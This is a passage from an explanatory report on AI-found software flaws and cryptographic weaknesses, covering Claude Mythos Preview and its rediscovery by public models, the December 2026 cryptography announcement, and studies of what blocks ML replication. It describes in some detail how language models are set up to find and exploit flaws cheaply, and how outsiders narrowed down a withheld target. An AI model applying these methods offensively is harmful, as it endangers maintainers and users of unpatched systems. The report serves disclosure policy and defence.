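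Other teams did not respond to Google's appeal with the restraint that several groups had shown over GPT-2. Schrottenloher wrote that he was following the field's usual practice of making results fully reproducible, and set aside the arguments about disclosure. The organisers of ECDSA.Fail also published everything. One of them, Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, had co-written Google's March paper, and Gidney and Khattar reviewed drafts of the contest's report.

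## Claude Mythos Preview: software flaws found again with public models

On 7 April 2026, a week after Google announced its quantum attack, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that had found thousands of flaws in widely used software. Anthropic withheld the details of the flaws and gave only selected companies and open-source developers access to the model, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Other companies soon tested whether public models would find the same flaws. The results depended mostly on how much code the testers asked the models to search.

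### What Anthropic described

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that over 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed. Anthropic therefore described only a few that had already been fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg, which many online services use to handle video, for 16 years. A third, in the operating system FreeBSD, let an outsider take full control of a machine over a network.

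Anthropic publicly described how it had searched. The team put each program on an isolated computer and, in a short prompt, essentially asked the model to find a vulnerability. One copy of the model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Other copies then each searched one file, starting with the most promising, and a final copy filtered out unimportant reports. Most of the flaws were memory errors, which an existing tool can confirm automatically and almost perfectly. Outsiders therefore knew the procedure but lacked the model and the locations of the unpatched flaws.

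### What the hashes prove

Anthropic also published cryptographic commitments to some of the withheld material. The April post lists 15 hashes made with SHA-3, a public standard. Each is the fingerprint of a report or a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its SHA-3 hash or to make a second file with the same hash. When Anthropic releases a file, anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the published one. A match proves that Anthropic had that exact file when it published the hash.

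Until then, the hash proves very little. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files "could be empty". Unlike Google's zero-knowledge proof, a hash doesn't show that the hidden result is real. But it helps rebuilders much less, because nobody can check a guessed flaw against Anthropic's hash without reproducing the whole report, character for character.

Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the document behind it no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw. The post still shows only hashes for all 15. Anthropic has since opened a public ledger for its wider programme, which held 7,349 hashes on 2 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash covers the flaw's location, a description and the steps to reproduce it, and the ledger names the affected project only when the disclosure period ends. The commitment dates come from Anthropic's own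 records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared, so outsiders can rely only on the day it appeared. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that the company was just asking for trust, and the ledger resolves that complaint only for the entries Anthropic has opened.

Most of the flaws Anthropic has reported are still unpatched. As of 22 May, it had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, or 6%, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to other developers in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November, it had reported 5,087 and maintainers had patched 629, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026). The number of reported but unpatched flaws had roughly tripled, to 4,458, and thousands more flaws were awaiting review.

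### Three companies test the published flaws

Three companies with products to sell tried the patched examples on other models. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, describes tests by AISLE, whose own AI system finds and repairs flaws. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* ends by promoting Vidoc's product for the same job. Semgrep, which published *Needles and haystacks* (2026), sells code-scanning software.

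| | AISLE | Vidoc | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code to search | The faulty function, with an explanation of its role | A named file, divided into parts | A whole file, then only the faulty function |
| Models | Eight, mostly small and cheap | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Those two and three others |
| Attempts per model | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| FreeBSD flaw | 8 of 8 models | 6 of 6 attempts | Whole file: 0 of 40 in full, 2 in part |
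| OpenBSD flaw | 1 of 8 models in full | 3 of 6 attempts, all by Opus | Whole file: 0 of 40 in full, 1 in part |

AISLE gave the models only the faulty function (a named block of code that does one job) from FreeBSD and told them that some of its data came from the network. All eight models found the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw is subtler, and one model that had found the FreeBSD flaw judged the OpenBSD code sound. Semgrep objects that AISLE's prompts practically described how the flaws worked. Fort acknowledges that AISLE did not test whether cheap models could search an entire codebase.

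A reader then asked whether the models could distinguish the repaired code from the faulty code. AISLE gave six of them FreeBSD's repaired function three times each, and they still reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 attempts. They had flagged the faulty version every time, so a warning was only one and a half times as likely for faulty code as for repaired code. If one function in 1,000 has a serious flaw, a warning with these error rates would raise the chance that a particular function is faulty from 0.1% to 0.15%. Models probably give fewer false alarms on ordinary code than on a function so similar to a faulty one. Still, AISLE's perfect score depended on somebody having already picked out the right function.

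Vidoc gave its models less help. It named the file to search, and the model under test split that file into parts and assigned an agent to each. FreeBSD's file had 42 parts, and Vidoc did not tell the models that the flaw was in the thirtieth. Searching a file cost less than $30. Both models also found a flaw in Botan, a cryptographic library, on every attempt, but they only partly identified the flaws in FFmpeg and in wolfSSL, another cryptographic library. In the closest attempt on wolfSSL, the model flagged a missing check in the right place but was wrong about what the check was for. Vidoc does not report how many false warnings the models gave.

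Semgrep found that Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts when it had to examine the whole file at once. The same model had found the flaw in all three attempts for Vidoc, probably because Vidoc's agents had to examine every part of the file, so a suspicious passage elsewhere could not distract them. When Semgrep supplied only the faulty function, 4 of the 40 answers contained all three parts of the explanation for the OpenBSD flaw, though one of the four concluded that the code was safe.

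AISLE and Semgrep disagree partly because they graded answers differently. Given only the FreeBSD function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the flaw and part of its mechanism in all 16 attempts. Semgrep counted none of these as a full success because its top grade also required details about the size of the error, but AISLE would probably have passed them all.

Academic researchers got results closer to Semgrep's. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three models the right files for six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. The models found the intended flaw in 6 of 54 attempts, and GPT-5.5 accounted for five of those six successes. More often, the models settled on a different, plausible problem in the same file. The results list one of the weaker models as Claude Opus 4.7, but its technical identifier belongs to Opus 4, from May 2025, so the total probably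 understates what the best public models could do.

The companies' conclusions suit their products. AISLE and Vidoc argue that the system around a model matters more than the model, and each sells such a system. Semgrep recommends using conventional software to pick out promising code before a model reads it. Anthropic benefits if people believe its model is exceptional. The measurements are more useful than the conclusions, and together they suggest that a model becomes much more likely to find a flaw as the tester narrows down where to look.

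### The price of not knowing where to look

Anthropic's costs allow a rough estimate of how much knowing the flaw's location is worth. Carlini and colleagues ran their search on OpenBSD a thousand times for a total of just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but they point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Somebody who knew the right file could have skipped the other 999 runs and saved more than 99% of the money. However, the full search also produced several dozen other findings, so not all of that money was wasted.

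For flaws like these, omitting the location therefore makes rebuilding harder than omitting any other detail. The location is just the name of a file and a function, which fits on one line. By comparison, OpenAI withheld 1.5 billion weights for GPT-2, and Google withheld a circuit with millions of gates.

A larger test shows how cheap rediscovery becomes once the file is known. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) used 95 flaws that their employer, AISLE, had found with AI in eight projects. They gave ten inexpensive models the files containing the flaws, with a median of 911 lines, but no description of the flaws. A second model checked whether each finding matched the original in cause, effect and the code involved. The best model found 65 of the 95 in four passes. Three cheap models found 70 in twelve passes for $66, or less than a dollar per flaw. The models reported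 about four findings for every match, so somebody would still have had to sort the real flaws from the rest.

Even when the models knew which file contained the flaw and had extra background about the code, all ten missed the same 11 flaws. Nine of these were in C, the language of most operating systems. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript but only 31% of those in C. Simecek and colleagues chose flaws that an AI system had already found, which probably made them easier for other models to find.

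### Flaws the testers already knew about

All these tests used flaws that their finders had already described in public. The testers knew which file to choose, a detail Anthropic was withholding for the other flaws, so none of the tests is strictly a reconstruction. The patched flaws may also be unrepresentative, since maintainers might have fixed the simplest or most urgent ones first. A model that detects the FreeBSD flaw may do much worse on one that Anthropic has not disclosed.

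The three companies did not try to match the exploit results in Anthropic's announcement, so their findings don't show that public models can exploit the flaws they find. In one of Anthropic's tests, on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Opus 4.6 had produced only two in several hundred attempts. AISLE asked its models how an attack might work but did not have them build one, and Vidoc did not attempt Anthropic's full FreeBSD attack.

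Better evidence would come from people who found the withheld flaws without knowing that Anthropic had them, and some of these cases can be identified afterwards from the ledger. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Garrity, of the security-data company VulnCheck, expects more such cases the longer findings wait for review. The 18 flaws were discovered independently, but nobody has established how many of the finders used AI.

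### Several finders at once

An *embargo*, which keeps a reported flaw secret until there is a fix, makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. In late April 2026, developers on oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software, began to doubt that this condition held.

Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, wrote that several independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws during embargoes. Kroah-Hartman (2026) added that the Linux kernel's maintainers were getting duplicate reports within the few days it took to merge a fix. In May, Bagnall (2026) estimated that finders reported "maybe a third" of the valid security flaws in Samba, a file-sharing program, more than once. By then the kernel's documentation warned that several researchers often found the same flaw with AI on the same day, according to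 Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*.

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, cites a 2017 estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. At that rate, the chance of rediscovery during a typical 90-day embargo is about 1.4%. If Samba's duplicates arrived within such a period, its rediscovery rate would be over 20 times as high.

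Anthropic has reported 4,458 flaws that remain unpatched. At the old rate, others would find about 64 of them in 90 days. If a third were rediscovered, the number would be nearly 1,500.

The true figure may lie well between the two. The older estimate covered flaws that people had kept for their own use, and these may have been unusually hard to find. Samba and Linux attract many researchers, who often use the same tools on the same code, while most of the 680 projects in Anthropic's programme probably get less attention. Bagnall also gave an impression rather than a count. But duplicate reports leave out anyone who finds a flaw and doesn't report it, including attackers.

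At least one such collision was dangerous. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, within six weeks. Lbath and colleagues note that someone tried to exploit the flaw before the embargo on disclosing it ended.

Some maintainers have stopped trying to keep these flaws secret. Tarreau (2026), a longtime Linux developer, now releases fixes immediately and leaves unnecessary details out of the accompanying notes, arguing that a determined person could find the same flaws by running a small model several times. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret", as Tom's Hardware reported. The Linux project now asks people to report such bugs publicly.

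Restricting the model also gave defenders a limited head start. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM 5.3, which anyone can download. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM 5.3 built a complete exploit in 12% of 410 attempts in Anthropic's comparison on browser engine flaws, against 14% for Mythos Preview. Outsiders had nearly matched the restricted model on that test after four months. Across twelve security benchmarks, open models were about eight months behind closed ones.

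### From patch to attack

Patching a flaw in open-source software reveals where it is, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. Bagnall therefore sees a reason to keep coordinating fixes even if others are likely to find the flaw. Language models make it easier to turn a patch into an exploit, so all the affected suppliers need to release their fixes together. Mythos Preview turned public patches for browser engine flaws into exploits within hours. GLM 5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only what was public when each came out.

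Records of real attacks do not yet show a clear acceleration. The American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. Lbath and colleagues studied flaws added to the catalogue within 90 days of their public record, and found a median gap between record and listing of two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Public exploit code appeared a median of five days after the record in 2026, up from one or two days in previous years.

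The security company Mandiant measures the average time from a patch to the first observed attack. This fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 5 days in 2023 and minus 7 days in 2025, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch. But most of that fall happened before AI systems were finding flaws in real software.

Attackers do not seem to exploit flaws found with AI more often than others. VulnCheck confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 such flaws (1.3%) in the first half of 2026, about the same rate as for all flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Lbath and colleagues suggest that the lack of change may be because defenders are keeping up with the extra flaws, or because attackers are not yet using these models widely or in ways that the catalogues record.

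## The December 2026 cryptography statement: no method and no named target

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Programmers can often repair a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, but when the mathematics of a cryptographic scheme is weak, everyone who uses the scheme may have to replace it. The companies did not disclose the target, the method, or how much easier the weaknesses make it to break anything. They also published no hash or zero-knowledge proof, so outsiders have less to work with than they had after Google's quantum announcement or Anthropic's reports of software flaws.

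The companies also tried to stop other people from repeating the search with their models. They tightened security around the most capable models and began adding safeguards to both commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

### Two warnings on one day

The US government had revealed the discoveries three days earlier, in two notices that seemed to conflict. The NSA, the government's code-breaking agency, issued one alone, telling the owners of national security systems, which hold classified information, to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) quotes its warning that the discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computers, presented "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other notice, the NSA, CISA and the White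 House's cyber office said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two.

Both notices could be accurate. Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library of the programming language Go, thinks the agencies wrote the joint notice for the general public. He points out that it rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread, so an attack could exist that few organisations can afford. Both notices could also be accurate if an attack is still years away, because spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once they have the means. The owner of a message that has to stay secret for ten years has good reason to change the encryption today, even if nobody will be able to break the current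 encryption for another five.

Investors reacted strongly. Bitcoin fell from about $59,600 at the close on 1 December, the day before the notices, to about $43,200 by the afternoon of 5 December. The companies' reassurance that day raised the price by about $1,400 within three minutes, less than a tenth of what it had lost, and the gain disappeared within hours. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply.

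People had other reasons for alarm besides the notices. Rumours had already spread that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with large consequences for encryption. The head of Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the web's traffic, then told people not to ignore the government's warning. He soon retreated to advising them to follow the NSA's guidance, according to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026). Bitcoin's fall therefore shows how worried traders were, but is weak evidence of how serious the weaknesses are.

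### HAWK and the lattice papers

Anthropic had been much more open in July about an attack on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let people prove that a message came from them. HAWK is a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack.

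Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published a full paper with demonstration code on 28 July. Publication endangered no one, because nobody was using HAWK to protect real data, and it warned NIST before it adopted the scheme. In the same post, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects, and suggested that universities, governments and industry should help decide. Within months, Anthropic faced a milder version of that question. People do use the cryptography in the December announcement, although the companies see no immediate threat.

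Anthropic's next disclosure followed two weeks of rumours, including false claims that someone had broken a widely used encryption system. On 30 November the company released four papers on lattice cryptography, which underlies the main post-quantum standards. One describes how a quantum computer could attack two of these standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and the other three support the security of lattice systems.

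A new panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, had seen the results in advance. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the panel concluded the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even at the standards' lowest security levels. The panel expected researchers to make the attack more efficient, but did not know whether it would ever become practical.

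| | HAWK, July | Lattice papers, November | Unnamed weaknesses, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | HAWK | ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Withheld |
| In use? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Method | Full paper and demonstration code | Full papers and computer-checked proofs | Withheld |
| Practical effect | Smallest version much weaker | None at present | "Not an immediate threat", in substance, and no figures |
| Who knew beforehand | HAWK's designers, officials and industry partners | A panel of cryptographers | The US government |

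The panel could calm fears about the lattice papers because anyone who doubted its assessment could read the papers. The nearest equivalent for the December findings is a comment by Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid. His comment makes it harder to dismiss the announcement as hype, but it gives other cryptographers nothing to check.

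### What outsiders can infer

The December statement reveals little more than that a result exists. Anthropic's July experiments suggest why even that could help. Mythos Preview at first would not seriously try to improve the known attacks on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, because it considered the task impossible. After a researcher repeatedly urged it to look for new ideas, it found an attack on a weakened version of AES that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still far from practical. During the HAWK search, one copy of the model rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another copy made it work. A model told that somebody else has succeeded may be slower to give up, as a human team may be. However, the researcher in the AES experiment had no such news and got the result just by continuing to urge the model on.

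Two laboratories succeeded separately, which is also evidence that others could. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider sees a 10% chance that such weaknesses are easy for current models to find. Each leading laboratory has a 50% chance of finding one within a year if they are easy, and a 5% chance if they are hard. Before any news, the outsider would give a particular laboratory a 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 9.5% chance. The estimate for the next laboratory rises to 29% after one succeeds, and to 46% after two out of two succeed.

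This calculation assumes that only those two laboratories tried. If another eighteen had tried and failed, the same announcement would suggest that the weaknesses were hard to find. The two searches may also have been less independent than they seem, since both companies train similar models on much of the same published research. The companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, a third team may well find them too, as often happens with software flaws. If they found different ones, there may be more left to discover.

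The companies' assurances that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the lattice papers are unrelated also help a searcher by ruling out possibilities. Suppose a searcher has 20 equally plausible targets that each take the same effort to examine. Ruling out five shortens a complete search by a quarter. If a later reassurance rules out ten more, only five remain and the full search is three-quarters shorter than it was at the start, even though nobody has named the right target. An exclusion saves less effort if the searcher already considered those targets unlikely.

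Outsiders began trying to identify the target by elimination on the first day. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance, published with its notice, listed encryption methods that the government has not approved, some of them common on secure websites, and advised operators to find and remove them. Valsorda compared this list with the methods the NSA would still accept and published a guess about the target within hours. The guess could be wrong, because the list includes methods that the NSA's earlier rules also left out, and some may be there only because of old policy. Even an uncertain guess can still help a searcher decide what to examine first.

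### Why defenders need the same information

A defender has to decide which methods to replace, what to replace them with and which systems to deal with first. The US government clearly recommended post-quantum cryptography as the replacement but mostly avoided saying which methods to replace. That recommendation reveals relatively little, since the government had been making it for years.

To be credible, even that advice needed a reassurance that the new standards were unaffected. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's notice because the post-quantum methods are relatively new and less studied. The lattice papers had also appeared only two days earlier. Without the reassurance, a cautious operator might have concluded that the secret weaknesses were in the methods the government was recommending, and waited.

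Organisations that cannot switch within weeks need to know which older methods they can safely use in the meantime. The NSA's guidance gave them temporary options, but every method it accepts as a stopgap looks less likely to be the unnamed target. The NSA could not have hidden this information from attackers without also hiding it from the organisations that needed it.

Knowing the target would help defenders set priorities. For example, if a company has 1,000 systems, 100 of which use the affected method, and can replace 20 a week, it would need five weeks to replace those 100 if it knew which they were. If it didn't know and worked through all the systems in random order, a vulnerable system would wait an average of about 25 weeks. The company can shorten this wait by starting with its most sensitive systems, as NIST advised on 3 December, but those may not be the vulnerable ones.

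NIST named no algorithms either. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that NIST's statement of confidence in the new standards seems to be about the published lattice research, not the secret findings. He also warns that a rushed replacement costs more than a planned one and can disable important systems.

The review panel that assessed the lattice papers had recommended that organisations combine methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker must break all of them. Organisations can do this without a named target. According to Martin, about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, usually in combination with an older method.

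### Arguments over the secrecy

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Both now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role in deciding "who sees what when", according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

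The companies also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument supports letting researchers search for weaknesses, though not necessarily publishing them. But it also implies that the method will not stay secret, so withholding it can only give defenders more time.

Soghoian, a security and privacy researcher, wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly. He understands that the people who know the details have had to promise secrecy and could lose access to further information if they broke that promise. This may be why so few academic cryptographers have publicly defended or criticised the decision. Valsorda found the NSA's advice frustratingly hard to interpret, but clear enough to start replacing methods and planning for worse attacks. His reaction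 suggests that specialists can act on an incomplete warning, though a company without a cryptographer would find that much harder.

Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. The agency was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give it a first look at important findings. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the research instead.

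### No reconstruction to date

Press reports up to 7 December mention no reconstruction, and the delay cannot yet be measured. On 6 December, Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards. Neither had said whether the weaknesses break those standards or only make them less secure than cryptographers had assumed.

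Even a successful reconstruction might be hard to recognise. If an outside team publishes a new attack, only people who know the secret can tell whether it matches, and they may not be free to say. A hash published on 5 December would at least have let the companies prove later what they had known that day.

The pauses may lengthen the delay, since they affect three of the laboratories best equipped to repeat the work, but they do not bind laboratories elsewhere. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Ninety days from the joint statement is 5 March 2027, before the companies' own deadline for replacing their cryptography. Epoch AI found that open models lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity, which would put the date in June or July, around that deadline. Both dates could be too late, because the models that found the weaknesses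 existed before the announcement, or too early, because a laboratory with an equally capable model would still have to look in the right place.

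## Which missing details block replication: evidence from machine learning studies

Each case so far concerns one result and a handful of teams, so it cannot show which omissions usually stop people. Researchers who study ordinary machine-learning papers have better numbers, because they have tried to repeat hundreds of results and recorded what was missing. The people who wrote those papers mostly had nothing dangerous to hide, and often left details out to save space or because the details seemed unimportant.

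### 255 papers without the authors' code

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to implement the methods in 255 papers, published between 1984 and 2017, without looking at their authors' code. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own program confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He allowed some leeway on speed, accepting, for example, a 300-fold improvement where a paper reported 700-fold. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%.

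Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper. Ten of them had a statistically significant link with success, including the five in this table.

| Feature | Papers | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| **Readings needed to write the program** | | |
| One | 45 | 100% |
| Two or three | 78 | 90% |
| Four or five | 57 | 58% |
| Six or more | 75 | 19% |
| **Hyperparameters** | | |
| Given | 192 | 72% |
| Missing | 55 | 38% |
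| **Pseudocode** | | |
| Almost as detailed as real code | 17 | 82% |
| Fairly complete outline | 102 | 66% |
| Terse list of steps | 57 | 40% |
| None | 79 | 73% |
| **Computer needed** | | |
| Desktop | 213 | 63% |
| Graphics processor | 29 | 83% |
| Cluster of machines | 10 | 0% |
| **Authors' response to questions** | | |
| Answered | 26 | 85% |
| Did not answer | 24 | 4% |

Readability had the strongest link with successful replication, but the measure is partly circular. Raff scored readability by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a more or less complete program, and he would naturally reread papers he was struggling to replicate.

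A terse list of steps was worse for replication than no pseudocode. Raff thinks this is because authors who leave out pseudocode often explain the method well in some other way, while readers of a terse list have to keep turning to other parts of the paper. DeepMind's pseudocode for AlphaFold 3 was far more detailed than such a list.

Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers, presumably the ones that were giving him trouble. He reproduced only one of the 24 papers for which nobody replied. The lack of replies may not fully explain those failures, because helpful authors may also write clearer papers, and a reply may have encouraged him to keep trying. Still, anyone rebuilding a dangerous result should expect no reply from its authors. This matters only if the text is not enough. Raff reproduced 139 of the other 205 papers without asking anybody, and the Brown students replicated GPT-2 without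 any answers from OpenAI.

Public data, a description of the authors' hardware and released code each made no significant difference to Raff's success, but he had deliberately not looked at the code.

Other people working from other papers may succeed less often than he did. He chose the papers himself, many of them for a software library he was writing, and some described well-known algorithms that lecture notes also explain. But he reproduced 27 of 28 papers on deep learning, the field that produced GPT-2 and AlphaFold. He suspects that public software has made it easier to rebuild methods that run on graphics processors.

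Some of his 93 failures might have become successes with more time. One paper took him four and a half years of occasional work. A follow-up, *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020), has dates for 90 of the 162 successes. Most were quick, but many took months or years.

### Thirty highly cited papers, 40 hours each

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, began with 30 papers, the ten most cited experimental AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight, including DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo, because replicating those would have required new data or special hardware. They spent up to 40 hours trying to replicate each of the other 22, using the original authors' code if it was public, without contacting those authors.

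An experiment passed if its output was identical to the original or led to the same conclusion. A paper was a full success if every experiment the team completed passed, and a partial success if only some did.

| What the authors shared | Papers | Full success | Partial success | Failure | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

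The team at least partly reproduced 86% of the papers with both code and data, 33% of those with data alone, and half of all the papers it attempted. The samples are small, but if code made no difference, a gap this large in favour of papers with code would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

Even incomplete or badly documented code helped, except when authors supplied it only as compiled programs, as Google did with parts of AlphaChip. The team reproduced neither of the two papers with this problem. Complete sharing does not guarantee success either. *CORE-Bench* (2024) examined a 2022 challenge in which 28 teams tried to reproduce papers with all their code and data available, and ten succeeded only partly.

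Gundersen and colleagues sorted the problems they encountered into 20 kinds. For each kind, they report how many papers had it and what share of those papers they failed to reproduce. The last column of this table gives that share as a number of papers.

| Problem | Papers with it | Not reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset online differs from the one in the paper | 5 | 5 |
| The paper does not explain how it divided the data for training and testing | 4 | 4 |
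| The authors did not share their cleaned or altered data | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous description of the experiment | 7 | 5 |
| Ambiguous description of the implementation | 12 | 7 |
| Missing hyperparameters or other experimental settings | 6 | 2 |
| Missing random seed | 4 | 0 |

Half of all the papers failed, so about half of the papers with a harmless problem should fail too. Papers with data problems failed much more often. All five papers with the wrong version of a dataset failed, which would happen less than 2% of the time if the version made no difference. But anyone who checks 20 kinds of problem in 22 papers should expect one or two striking patterns by luck.

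The last row shows that such counts can be misleading. Leaving out the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, cannot make a result easier to repeat. The team lists a missing seed as a problem with the code, so it probably noticed missing seeds mainly in papers that had shared their code, and the results of those papers could usually be repeated anyway.

The 40-hour limit also made some slow rebuilds count as failures. In 12 of the 22 attempts, the team ran out of time before finishing every experiment, and lack of time was the only reason three of the five papers with no result failed. Those three show that a rebuild can take more than a working week, a delay that would barely hinder a determined attacker.

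### Choices that never reach the paper

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) shows how sensitive a result can be to details that most readers would ignore, such as the random seed. The researchers trained programs to control simulated robots and scored them by the total reward they earned. They ran an algorithm called TRPO ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the average scores differed so much that, by a standard statistical test, the groups would have appeared to come from different methods.

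According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson's team reviewed used five seeds or fewer. A team that rebuilds such a method perfectly may therefore miss or match the published score by chance.

Henderson and colleagues also compared three public versions of TRPO with the same hyperparameters.

| Version of TRPO | Score on the running robot | Score on the hopping robot |
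|---|---|---|
| The inventors' original code | 1,939 | 2,674 |
| A university research library | 834 | 1,303 |
| OpenAI's later library | 205 | 2,828 |

Of the three programs, OpenAI's was the best at hopping and by far the worst at running. All three implement nominally the same algorithm but differ in details that publications often leave out.

Hyperparameters can matter even more. PPO, the successor to TRPO, scored 2,790 on the hopping robot with a network of two 64-neuron layers, but only 61 with layers of 400 and 300 neurons. The larger network may have needed a different learning rate or clipping limit. Someone who guesses one setting wrong may therefore have to change several others before the method works.

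In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) asked why the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO outperforms its predecessor, TRPO. Researchers usually credited clipping, which limits each update. But PPO's standard code also contained nine choices that the PPO paper barely described or did not mention. For example, the code divided rewards by a running measure of their spread, set the starting weights in an unusual way and sometimes lowered the learning rate during training.

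Engstrom and colleagues tested both algorithms with and without such extras, and trained at least 80 programs for each score.

| Simulated robot | TRPO, plain | TRPO with extras | PPO, plain | PPO with extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

On the walker task, switching algorithms changed the score by at most 242 points, while adding the extras changed it by as much as 557. On the humanoid task, the older algorithm with the extras beat the newer one, and PPO with the extras but no clipping scored 831, slightly more than the standard version. A reader who copied the paper's main idea but left out the extras would have missed the details that mattered more.

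Plain PPO was still usable, earning 83% to 85% of the full version's score on all three robots. The team had searched for good hyperparameters for each version, so a competent rebuilder with time to experiment could expect roughly the same result. In *DAPO*, by contrast, plain GRPO reached less than two-thirds of DeepSeek's score before the team found its fixes.

### The settings missing from Google's breast-screening paper

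McKinney and colleagues at Google Health reported in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (Nature, January 2020) that their system predicted cancer from X-rays better than human experts and reduced false alarms by 5.7 percentage points in American data and 1.2 points in British data. Google did not release the code or the model, but maintained that the written description was detailed enough for others to repeat the work with public software.

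Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues disagreed in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (2020). They listed the training settings for the system's three networks, which assessed individual lesions, whole breasts and complete cases.

| Setting | Lesion network | Breast network | Case network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Missing | Given | Missing |
| Changes to the learning rate during training | Missing | Given | Missing |
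| Method of adjusting the weights | Given | Given | Missing |
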